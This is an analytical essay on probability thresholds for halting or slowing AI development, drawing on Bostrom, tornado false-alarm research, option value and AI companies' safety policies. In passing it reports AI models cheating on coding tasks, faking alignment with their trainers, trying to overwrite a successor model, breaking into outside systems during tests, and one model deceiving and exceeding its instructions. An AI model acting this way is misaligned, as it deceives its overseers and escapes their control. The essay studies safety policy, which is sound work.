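Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause in AI development, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Three of them could plausibly increase the risk of extinction.

Halting might move development to less careful companies or countries. Suppose a careful developer's system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careless rival's has a 10% chance. If the careful developer halts and the rival takes its place, the danger doubles. The careful developer should therefore halt only if it thinks the chance of being replaced is below 50%. If the rival would have gone ahead anyway, the risk from its system is not a reason to keep going, unless the careful developer's system would have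 protected people from the rival's.

Progress might also resume too suddenly. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, developers could leap ahead when it ends, and society would have no experience of the systems in between. If the pause gives researchers time to reduce the danger from 5% to 3%, but the leap adds more than two percentage points, the pause has increased the danger overall. In Bostrom's more extreme version, the pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on ordinary computers, by which time nobody can control them.

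Finally, a pause would prolong exposure to other dangers, such as new biological weapons, that advanced AI might help to reduce. If those dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, and safe AI would halve that chance, a ten-year pause adds about half a percentage point to the risk of extinction. The pause is then worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of extinction from AI by more than that.

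Bostrom calls such failures "many and quite plausible" but gives no probabilities for them. He thinks the least risky pause is a voluntary one by the leading developer, which ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at only a few months, so such a pause could not remove much danger.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want a much broader halt. As Bostrom describes it, their proposed global ban would cover advanced AI, its computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. If it worked, careless developers could not move elsewhere, and much less unused progress would build up that could cause a sudden leap. Bostrom replies that tight global enforcement could make the ban permanent or lead towards worldwide totalitarianism, while loose enforcement would leave development to the least cooperative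 countries.

The disagreement is also about how much danger a halt would remove. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Suppose a halt had a 20% chance of causing extinction some other way. It would still be worth doing if it removed a 95% chance of extinction, but clearly not if it removed only a 1% chance.

*Will there be warning shots?*, a page that accompanies their book, argues against waiting for clearer evidence. It points out that Anthropic's models have cheated on coding problems and pretended to share their trainers' aims, and that an OpenAI model tried to overwrite its successor. They argue that a clearer warning may never come, because an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. They also say a disaster involving a weaker AI might lead people to the wrong remedy, such as racing to build a better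 AI for defence.

These incidents are evidence about p, the danger that a halt would remove, but provide little evidence about a, the danger that it would add. Bostrom's list doesn't establish the size of a either, because it contains possibilities rather than measurements. Until there is better evidence, a person who puts the danger from AI at 5% has a strong case for a halt if they think a halt would cause a catastrophe one time in 1,000, but a weak case if they think it would do so one time in 20.

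### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

Two more items on Bostrom's list concern future warnings. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later. If people ignore a call for a pause and no disaster follows, they may stop believing those who made it.

Tornado warnings provide some of the best evidence of this effect, because roughly three-quarters of American ones are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. This is strong evidence in that it counts actual casualties, but it can't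 show whether the victims had ignored a warning.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues later asked people what they had done, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), interviewing 804 people by telephone within weeks of 17 weather events. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. But a county's actual share of false alarms did not predict how common people there thought false alarms were. If people don't notice the false alarms, something else about those counties may explain their behaviour.

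*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that people who thought warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would respond to a hypothetical warning. Missed tornadoes can also damage trust, so a forecaster cannot protect it just by warning less often.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), the largest of these surveys, found that the actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people had taken protective action. It surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. The share of false alarms in their counties averaged almost 90%, but they guessed about 39%. Those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have taken protective action, perhaps because people who often take shelter remember more of the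 times when nothing happened. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to heed the next warning, though 44% said they would be more critical of it.

Explaining false alarms may also help. According to *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023), one false alarm usually does not weaken the response to the next warning if people understand why it happened. The same is not true of repeated false alarms.

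### An experiment with icy roads

Experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so salting minimized expected losses whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20%. A computer advised most of the students, using a different threshold for each group.

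*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the detailed results for 354 students over 60 nights, 18 of them freezing. The compliance score in the table compares the students' choices with those of students who received no advice. A score of 1 means the advice made no difference, and a higher score means students followed it more.

| Advice threshold | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Freezes missed | Compliance score |
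|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 1.00 |

Lowering the threshold from 20% to 10% added nine false alarms and reduced compliance. Raising it to 30% brought no significant improvement, and compliance also fell at 40%, perhaps because the advice had missed most of the freezes. Telling students the probability of a freeze worked better. Among those whose advice used the 20% threshold, it raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the expected cost from about $1,050 a night to $991. A summary by the Society for Risk Analysis describes the cry-wolf effect in the experiment as moderate. The experiment also used play money, which is a poor substitute for a danger to life.

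### Why the threshold stops falling

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) turns Aesop's fable into a calculation. Running to help costs the villagers $60 of work, and a wolf would kill sheep worth $600. If the villagers always come, the boy should shout whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though most of his shouts may then be false alarms.

Now suppose that fewer villagers come when the boy shouts at weaker signs. Let x be his threshold, and suppose that a share x of the villagers respond, so that everyone comes if he shouts only when certain and nobody comes if he shouts all the time. Suppose also that every probability of a wolf, from 0 to 100%, is equally common. If responding costs almost nothing, the harm that his warnings prevent is proportional to

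x(1 − x²)

The first x is the share of villagers who respond, and 1 − x² is proportional to the number of real wolves he warns about. Their product, x(1 − x²), is largest when x is 1/√3, or about 58%.

The table also includes a milder effect, with a response rate of x^0.2. In that case, 79% of villagers respond at a threshold of 30%, 63% at 10% and 40% at 1%.

| K | Best threshold if everyone responds | Mild cry-wolf effect | Strong cry-wolf effect |
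|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 33% | 59% |
| 99 | 1% | 30% | 58% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 30% | 58% |

The best threshold stops falling as the possible loss grows because each needless warning makes people less likely to respond to real ones. A more valuable flock gives the shepherd more reason to warn about unlikely wolves, but also more reason to make sure the villagers still come when a wolf is almost certain. The two effects grow together, so a larger loss does not lower the threshold any further.

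Roulston and Smith assumed these response curves rather than measuring them. If nine villagers in ten always came and only the tenth followed the strong version, the best threshold would be about 5.5% when responding costs almost nothing. They also found that when near-certain warnings are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, adjusting the threshold reduces the total cost by less than 5%. The tornado surveys suggest that the real effect may be weak, so Roulston and Smith's result is better evidence that a limit can exist than that it lies at 58%.

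Forecasters have nevertheless used high thresholds. Roulston and Smith report that Britain's Met Office issued early warnings of severe weather only when the probability reached 60%. American tornado forecasters have also raised their threshold and miss more storms as a result, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons sees merit in fewer false alarms, but his study with Sutter found that false alarms and shorter notice affected casualties about equally. It concluded that forecasters could not save lives by reducing one while increasing the other.

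### When crying wolf matters for extinction

The cry-wolf effect matters more to people who must persuade governments or rival companies to halt than to a developer, which can withhold its own model without persuading anyone else. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some later AI system will kill everyone unless people heed a call to stop it. If a needless halt today makes them five percentage points less likely to heed that call, it raises the chance of extinction by 0.5 percentage points. The threshold for today's halt is then about 0.5%, instead of 1 in 80,000.

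Even if the needless halt made people only a twentieth of a percentage point less likely to listen, the threshold would still be about 1 in 16,000. A small loss of credibility can matter a lot when the danger today is tiny, but it is a much weaker reason to ignore a danger of 5%, which is ten times the higher of these thresholds.

AI warnings also differ from tornado warnings in that people may never learn whether an alarm was false, whereas they can see whether a tornado came. If a halt prevents a catastrophe, nobody sees that catastrophe, so the halt may look like a mistake.

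Accurate warnings of unlikely dangers have a similar problem. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a story on the Effective Altruism Forum, villagers call a boy an alarmist because no wolf appears, though he had warned only of a 5% chance. If his estimates are right and the dangers are independent, there is about a 60% chance that no wolf will appear after any of ten such warnings.

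Waiting until the danger is more certain may not keep people's attention either. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people also get used to real warning signs. They expect each new attempt by an AI to escape to seem less newsworthy than the last, until one succeeds.

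## Does the choice have to be between halting and proceeding?

Besides halting or proceeding, a developer can test a model for longer, release it to a few customers, watch how people use it, or wait a year. AI companies already tighten their safeguards as models become more capable. Such measures usually cost less than a halt and remove less of the danger, so each has its own threshold.

### A threshold for each measure

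A measure is worth taking when

p × r × L > c

where p is the probability of danger, r is the share of the danger that the measure removes, L is the loss from a catastrophe and c is the cost of the measure. The threshold is therefore c/(r × L). This is the same rule as before. Taking the measure needlessly costs c, and leaving it out when the system is dangerous costs r × L − c, so 1/(1 + K) comes to c/(r × L).

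The table uses the earlier loss of $80 quadrillion, with invented figures for the cost and effect of each measure.

| Measure | Cost | Share of danger removed | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra tests | $1 billion | 10% | 1 in 8 million |
| Limited release with monitoring | $20 billion | 30% | 1 in 1.2 million |
| One-year delay | $1 trillion | 50% | 1 in 40,000 |
| Halt | $10 trillion | 90% | 1 in 7,200 |

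A huge potential loss therefore justifies many minor precautions at a much lower probability of danger than a ban would require. At a probability of one in a million, the tests and the limited release are worthwhile, but the delay and the halt are not.

If the developer can choose only one measure, it should compare each with the next cheaper one. A halt removes 40 percentage points more of the danger than a one-year delay and costs $9 trillion more, so it is the better choice only when the danger exceeds about 1 in 3,600, which is twice the threshold that would apply if a delay were not an option.

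Intermediate measures also help when the danger is too small to justify a halt. If the model passes the earlier pass/fail test twice, and the results are independent, a 1% prior falls to about 1 in 32,000. A developer choosing only between halting and proceeding would then release the model to everyone, but the best of the four measures is the limited release, which is worth about $730 billion more than an unrestricted one.

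But these measures do not remove the case for a halt when the danger is large. On these figures, a 5% danger is nearly 180 times the threshold at which a halt becomes the best choice. Someone who opposes a halt when the danger is 5% has to argue that it would cost far more than $10 trillion, which is only $1,250 per person. If a permanent halt gave up benefits as large as those in Charles Jones's 4.9% example, the threshold for a halt would be above 5%, but the threshold for the tests would hardly change.

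A larger loss lowers every threshold in the same proportion. If counting future generations makes the loss ten million times greater, a halt is justified when the probability of catastrophe is above 1 in 72 billion, and the developer is again unlikely to find strong enough evidence to avoid halting.

### The value of waiting

A temporary halt can be worthwhile even when a permanent one is not, because the developer may learn something in the meantime. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) worked out this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* for land that can be either preserved or developed, and whose future value in its natural state is uncertain. A forest left standing can still be cut down later, but nobody can restore the original forest once it is gone. Fisher and Hanemann (1986) restated the result in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental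 Protection*, writing that a decision-maker who ignores the chance of learning more always understates the net benefit of preserving the land, and so leans too far towards developing it at once, even if they don't mind risk.

Economists call the gain from waiting the quasi-option value. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better immediate choice.

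The developer's original table assigned a loss of 9,900 units to a miss and 100 to a false alarm, so the threshold was 1%. Suppose waiting a month loses 5 units and shows for certain whether the model is dangerous. If p is the probability that it is dangerous, releasing it at once has an expected extra loss of 9,900 × p. Waiting is therefore better than releasing when p is above about 0.05%, a twentieth of the threshold for a permanent halt. Waiting is also better than withholding the model for good when p is below 95%. At a p of 0.5%, releasing at once loses 49.5 units on average and waiting loses 5, so the quasi-option value is 44.5 units.

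Waiting gains nothing if it can't reduce the uncertainty. The OECD also points out that both waiting and acting can be irreversible. A government that waits to learn more about climate change avoids spending money it could not recover, but more carbon dioxide builds up in the meantime. Similarly, a developer that waits can still release its model later, but it can't bring back people the model would have helped save.

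Fisher and Hanemann assume that new information arrives whatever the decision-maker does. This is only partly true of AI, because developers learn some things about a model only when people use it. If most of the evidence comes from use, a developer may learn more from a small, reversible release than from waiting.

### Does expecting to learn always favour caution?

Expecting to know more later can also be a reason to worry less now. If scientists will soon learn how harmful a substance is, society can adjust its use then instead of making sacrifices that may prove unnecessary.

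Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, compare two societies that use a possibly toxic substance over two periods. Both start with the same beliefs, but one expects better evidence before the second period. The harm depends on the total amount used, much as warming depends on the carbon dioxide already in the air. The society that expects better evidence will make better choices later, so it has less reason to be cautious today. But it will also change its behaviour more in response to what it learns, which makes its future less certain and gives it a reason to use less now.

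The balance depends on people's risk aversion and on their prudence, which measures how much more they save when their future income becomes less certain. Gollier and colleagues find that expected learning favours more precaution now only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. (The condition is exact for small risks, for risks with two possible outcomes, and for a family of utility functions that includes the power function.)

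With the power utility function that Jones and Weitzman used, expecting to learn is by itself a reason for more caution today only if the parameter is below 1. At their usual value of 2, it is a reason to take fewer precautions, unless irreversibility, which favours caution, outweighs this effect. In a simulation with a parameter of 0.5, the prospect of better evidence cut use in the first period from 10 units to 4, and to less than 2 when society could not undo its earlier use. With logarithmic utility, learning made no difference until the evidence was good enough for irreversibility to matter, and then it favoured caution.

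This result is most relevant to harms that build up with use, such as growing dependence on AI, because society can make up for too much use today by using less later. Extinction would leave nobody to make that adjustment, so Arrow and Fisher's argument is a better guide to extinction risk.

### Adopting a technology gradually

Governments can let a technology spread first to the parts of the economy where it would do least harm, instead of stopping it everywhere. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have harmful uses that nobody has yet discovered. If a disaster reveals them, some sectors using it will be unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, which might be unable to give up chatbots even after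 it became clear that they harmed learning.

In their main example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the technology are then stuck with it, and the damage is between one and five times what each produces. Every year without a disaster is some evidence that none is coming, so by Bayes' rule the probability falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 such years and 3% after 40.

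The best policy is to adopt the new technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, then speed up adoption as confidence grows. When the new technology improves by 0.6 percentage points a year more than the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years. The formula implies that no sector should switch for roughly the first 18 years, partly because the two technologies start out equally good.

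If the new technology improves 1.8 percentage points a year faster than the old one, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. Faster improvement makes the technology more useful, but it also makes its misuse more damaging. And when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a short delay loses only a small part of them. The effect reverses only when the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, and faster improvement then means adoption should be faster.

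Private companies would adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong order, since the sectors where it could harm society most aren't always those where it could harm the companies most. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use or setting up a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies in less dangerous sectors are free to choose whether to adopt it and those in other sectors have to wait until a set date.

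The example works only if society can learn about the danger without using the technology widely, which Acemoglu and Lensman assume for simplicity. It also counts each year without a disaster as evidence of safety. That is reasonable for misuse that people would gradually notice, but much less so for an AI system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to misbehave. They also assume that half the affected sectors can switch back after a disaster. For a danger that would kill everyone, spreading adoption over many sectors helps only if there is a warning from an early sector first.

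### How long should a developer wait for safety research?

Bostrom's paper on superintelligence also asks how long to delay a launch when safety research makes it less dangerous each year but people keep dying in the meantime. In his basic model, the best time to launch is when the danger has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (2.5%), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (about 0.07%) and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the danger. If each year's work removes 10% of the remaining danger, the threshold is about 19%. If it removes half, the threshold is 3.4%. With no progress at all, it rises to the 97% of his simplest model.

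The table gives the best delay in years, calculated from Bostrom's formula. The columns show how much of the remaining danger each year of work removes.

| Danger now | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 18.0 | 13.8 | 9.4 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

Most of the delays are short. The longest come when progress is fairly slow, because each year still removes a useful part of the danger but the work takes many years. Delays are shorter when progress is fast, because the work is soon finished, and when there is almost no progress, because waiting achieves little. At a danger of 5%, delaying is worthwhile only if a year's work would remove more than about 37% of the danger.

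People who care less about distant years should wait longer. If safety work removes 10% of the danger each year, discounting the future by 3% a year raises the best delay from 0.7 to 2.6 years when the danger starts at 20%, and from 9.4 to 11.3 years when it starts at 50%. Counting future generations would favour even longer delays.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a developer has built the system but before releasing it, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it in their work. He suggests weeks or months of rapid progress, then about a year of fairly fast progress, and slower progress after that. Under these assumptions, the best pause after the system is built is often a few months or years. Speeding up earlier development to reach this stage sooner can even make sense.

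This pattern is a plausible guess that hasn't been measured. It also depends on the system being safe to study before launch. The Claude models that broke into outside systems did so during tests, so a developer can't assume that pausing before release removes all the danger.

In another version, the developer doesn't know how dangerous its system is and runs a test each time its work has cut the danger by a fifth. The probability of failing the test equals the danger, so a single pass hardly distinguishes a system with a 10% danger, which passes 90% of the time, from one with a 20% danger, which passes 80%. Even so, testing improves the expected outcome, because the developer can launch sooner after several passes and wait longer after several failures. The developer does better by deciding in advance how to respond to each result than by fixing a launch date. Bostrom adds that the value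 of testing depends on whether the people in charge will let the results affect their decision.

### How much is it worth spending on safety?

Jones asks how much society should spend to make AI less dangerous if AI development goes ahead. If a life is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure American government agencies use, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than America's annual economic output per person, about $85,000. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up roughly 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

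How much to spend also depends on how far spending would reduce the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts with a 1% risk of extinction after ten years. He assumes that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's output would achieve half of that maximum reduction. He finds that society should spend 15.8% of its output each year, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. He then ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, in which the risk without spending ranged from zero to 2%. Even though he gave no weight to future generations, spending at least 1% of output a year was justified in 65% of the simulations. Spending nothing was best in 33%.

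However, the main example seems to understate the cost, because its equations appear to include one year of spending instead of ten. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. The risk would fall by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life.

Counting all ten years means each result in Jones's ten-year examples applies to a risk ten times as high. Spending is then worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%, so at a risk of 1% the best amount to spend is zero. At a risk of 5%, society should spend 8.3% of its output each year, the figure Jones gives for a risk of 0.5%. The share of simulations that justify spending would also be lower than he reports. His broader conclusion, that society should spend a great deal on AI safety, still holds for people who accept the 5% or 10% estimates from the 2023 survey, but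 not for those who put the risk at 1% and share his other assumptions.

The threshold of 2.4% is also far above the 1 in 8 million for the tests in the first table. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how much danger spending can remove. Jones's example assumes that spending a year's output, nearly $30 trillion for the United States, removes only a quarter of the danger, while the table assumes that $1 billion removes a tenth. The first safety measures a society adopts may be much more effective per dollar than the average over trillions of dollars, but nobody has measured the effectiveness of either against extinction. Someone deciding how much to spend therefore needs evidence about both the size of the danger and how well safety measures work.

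### When partial measures fall short

A safety measure may prevent many accidents but barely reduce the risk of the worst case. Suppose a $1 billion monitoring system stops 90% of ordinary misuse but removes only 1% of the danger of extinction. The system is worth buying for that 1% alone if the chance of extinction is above 1 in 800,000, which it may easily be. But 99% of the danger remains, so the case for a halt is almost as strong as before. The number of incidents a company prevents can therefore be a poor guide to how much safer it has made its system.

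Combined measures can share a flaw, just as repeated tests can. Five independent measures that each halve the danger leave about 3% of the original danger, but a 10% chance that one flaw defeats all five raises the expected remainder to about 13%.

A pause can also be wasted. Bostrom warns that under badly designed rules, companies could spend it on paperwork that does nothing about the real risks. A national security exemption could move the work into military programmes, with less public oversight and perhaps less skill at making AI safe. He thinks rules that allow a release once a system meets a safety standard are better in theory than an outright ban, but doubts that officials could define the standard precisely enough.

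A pause may also be hard to end. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates at the edge of cold water. Whenever the launch date arrives, they may put it off again because the immediate risk feels larger than it did from a distance. Even people who don't change their minds could keep extending a pause. If those in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each generation may prefer to wait a few decades and then hand the decision to another with the same preference. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he worries more if a single company or an international body controls the timing.

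A gradual release is safer only if the developer can reverse its steps. Suppose the developer runs the model on its own computers and can switch it off in time to prevent four-fifths of the damage. The cost of a miss in the original table then falls from 9,900 units to 1,980, and the threshold rises from 1% to 4.8%. If the developer instead publishes the model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies, so the threshold stays at 1%. At a danger of 3%, the developer could therefore offer the model as a service but should not publish it. This reasoning doesn't apply to a catastrophe that could happen on first use, because the developer would have no time to switch the model off.

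## What thresholds do AI developers and lawmakers use?

Most of the rules that AI companies and governments have adopted require a developer to act when a model can do a particular dangerous thing, or when nobody can show that it can't. These rules do not mention probability. The required action may range from adding a filter to stopping development.

### When a developer cannot rule out danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models, although it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time allowed the company to release a model with ordinary protections only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from certain dangerous capabilities. One was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

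Opus 4 clearly outperformed its predecessor on some related tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company "could not rule out the need" for the stronger safeguards, so it adopted them as a precaution.

Under this standard, the developer needs positive evidence of safety, but Anthropic gave no figure for how much. The table shows what three possible meanings of "ruled out" would require. The last two columns use the earlier pass/fail test, which catches 95% of dangerous models and passes 90% of safe ones. "Dangerous" here means only that the model has the capability. A catastrophe would also require someone to misuse it.

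| Confidence needed | Implied K | Highest prior that one pass can clear | Highest prior that two independent passes can clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 49% | 94% |
| 99% | 99 | 15% | 77% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 1.8% | 24% |

As models improve, the prior rises, and a test that used to clear them no longer does. Anthropic (2026) ran into this problem with a different threshold, for models that can automate AI research. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

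For Opus 4, the rule led to safeguards, not a halt. Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI models that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic paid outsiders to find ways around them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* also describes more than 100 security controls that make it harder to steal a model, including limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems. The safeguards required some extra computing and blocked some questions from legitimate users, but Anthropic could remove the safeguards if it later found them unnecessary. A low threshold makes sense when a false alarm does so little harm. If the same standard triggered a permanent halt, it would stop every model whose developer lacked strong evidence of safety.

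Anthropic also said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4, the next level of safeguards. The forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objects that the company had promised in 2023 to define that level before reaching ASL-3 but had not done so publicly. Anthropic had dropped the promise in March 2025, on the grounds that dangerous capabilities do not come in neat levels. Outsiders could therefore read which capabilities would require stronger safeguards, but not the full list of those safeguards.

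### How Anthropic words the test now

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The July 2026 version recommends that developers across the industry provide a "strong argument" that a catastrophe will not become significantly more likely, but Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard alone. The company argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

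Anthropic now commits to delaying development and release in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that could automate AI research and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when all its competitors with such models can make strong arguments for safety and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. In other cases it says it would "strongly consider" a pause. This follows the earlier reasoning about careless rivals, but Anthropic does not say how likely it must be that a rival would take its place before continuing is justified. A company that wants to continue has a reason to overestimate that likelihood. The policy partly guards against this by requiring the board and an independent trust to approve any decision that relies heavily on what competitors are doing.

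Anthropic must also publish a report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. This comes close to requiring the company to state K, but it answers in words rather than numbers. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents in which the company's models had broken into outside systems. Releasing the model implies a K below 99 if "low" means one in 100, but K could be as high as about 100,000 if it means one in 100,000.

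In the same card, Anthropic words the test differently for known and new weapons. For known chemical and biological weapons, it finds it hard to say with full confidence whether the model crosses the threshold, and "conservatively" treats the model as if it does. This is close to the 2025 standard. For new weapons, the test is whether the model could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need. Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that it could not.

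The evidence for that judgement is mixed. Biologists who tested the model gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for how much it would help, and no expert rated it equal to a world leader. Anthropic also found that it had few new ideas and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. But in an exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, graders could not reliably distinguish general biologists' plans from specialists' plans when both groups used the model. Seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, notes how much the decision depends on such labour-intensive tests.

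In June, Anthropic had called the same decision about the earlier Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. Under the 2025 wording, that much doubt would probably have been enough to require stronger safeguards. Anthropic still restricted access to some advanced biology on both models, which is close to what it plans to do under its policy when a model crosses the threshold. It was therefore taking a precaution with little downside at a lower probability of danger than its formal test required.

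### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets rules for two levels of capability. OpenAI cannot release a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs such safeguards during development, so this rule can halt the work before there is anything to release. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal group reviews reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendation, but a board committee oversees their decision.

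The company's best-known decision to hold back a model had a different basis. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. That would have made a tendency to exceed instructions more dangerous.

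These reasons concern how the model tended to behave, whereas the High and Critical levels are about a model's capabilities. A rule based only on capability could have allowed GPT-6.1 Astra.

The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra probably did not require a high K. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited only a month or so longer for a better model. Suppose releasing GPT-6.1 Astra had a 1% chance of causing serious harm. Shelving it was then the right choice if that harm would have been more than 99 times as bad as the delay. The case shows that a leading company will stop a release when a replacement is close, but it is weak evidence of what the company would do if the safety problem might take years to solve.

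### Why companies set limits on capabilities

Other industries do set numerical limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from American aviation and British nuclear power. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West) adds two limits proposed by Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered nuclear risk analysis. The table shows the K at which each limit would be the threshold and the expected loss at that limit, assuming $10 million a life and 200 people on the aircraft.

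| Limit | Probability | K | Expected loss at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner failure that prevents a safe landing, per flight-hour | 1 in a billion | 1 billion | $2 per flight-hour |
| British nuclear plant, "unacceptable" yearly risk of death to a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | $1,000 per person |
| British nuclear plant, "broadly acceptable" yearly risk | 1 in a million | 1 million | $10 per person |
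| Starr's upper limit for nuclear power, per person per year | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | $1,000 per person |
| Starr's design target, per person per year | 1 in 100 million | 100 million | 10 cents per person |

The aviation limit is much too strict for deciding whether to fly at all, since 200 passengers will gladly pay more than $2 between them for an hour's flight. It makes sense as a target for designers, who can often make an aircraft safer at a small cost per flight. A numerical limit therefore shows what K its authors accept only if the alternative to meeting it is to halt. Otherwise it may show how cheaply engineers can reduce the risk.

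Koessler and her colleagues think AI companies should define limits of this kind too. A limit set in advance makes it harder for executives to decide that a risk is acceptable just because they want to release a product. It also lets companies change their safety measures as they learn more, as long as the risk stays below the limit. But estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and a company that has to stay below a limit has a reason to produce a low estimate.

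They therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. As an invented example, suppose a regulator accepts at most a one-in-10,000 yearly chance that a model leads to a biological attack, and that ten groups a year attempt one. A model that adds 0.001 percentage points to each group's chance of success just reaches the limit, so the capability threshold should be set there. A model that adds 0.1 percentage points would create a 1% yearly risk, and its safeguards would have to stop 99% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed because of it. Testers then measure how much each model helps, and don't have to estimate the chance of an attack again for every release.

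Anthropic and OpenAI both use capability thresholds, but neither publishes a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe that it based them on. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the thresholds are too strict or too lax for the risk they are supposed to control.

Capability thresholds can also be hard to apply. Anthropic says its threshold for automated AI research "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it changed the definition in April 2026 and again in July. Under the current version, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped double the rate of progress.

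### What the law requires

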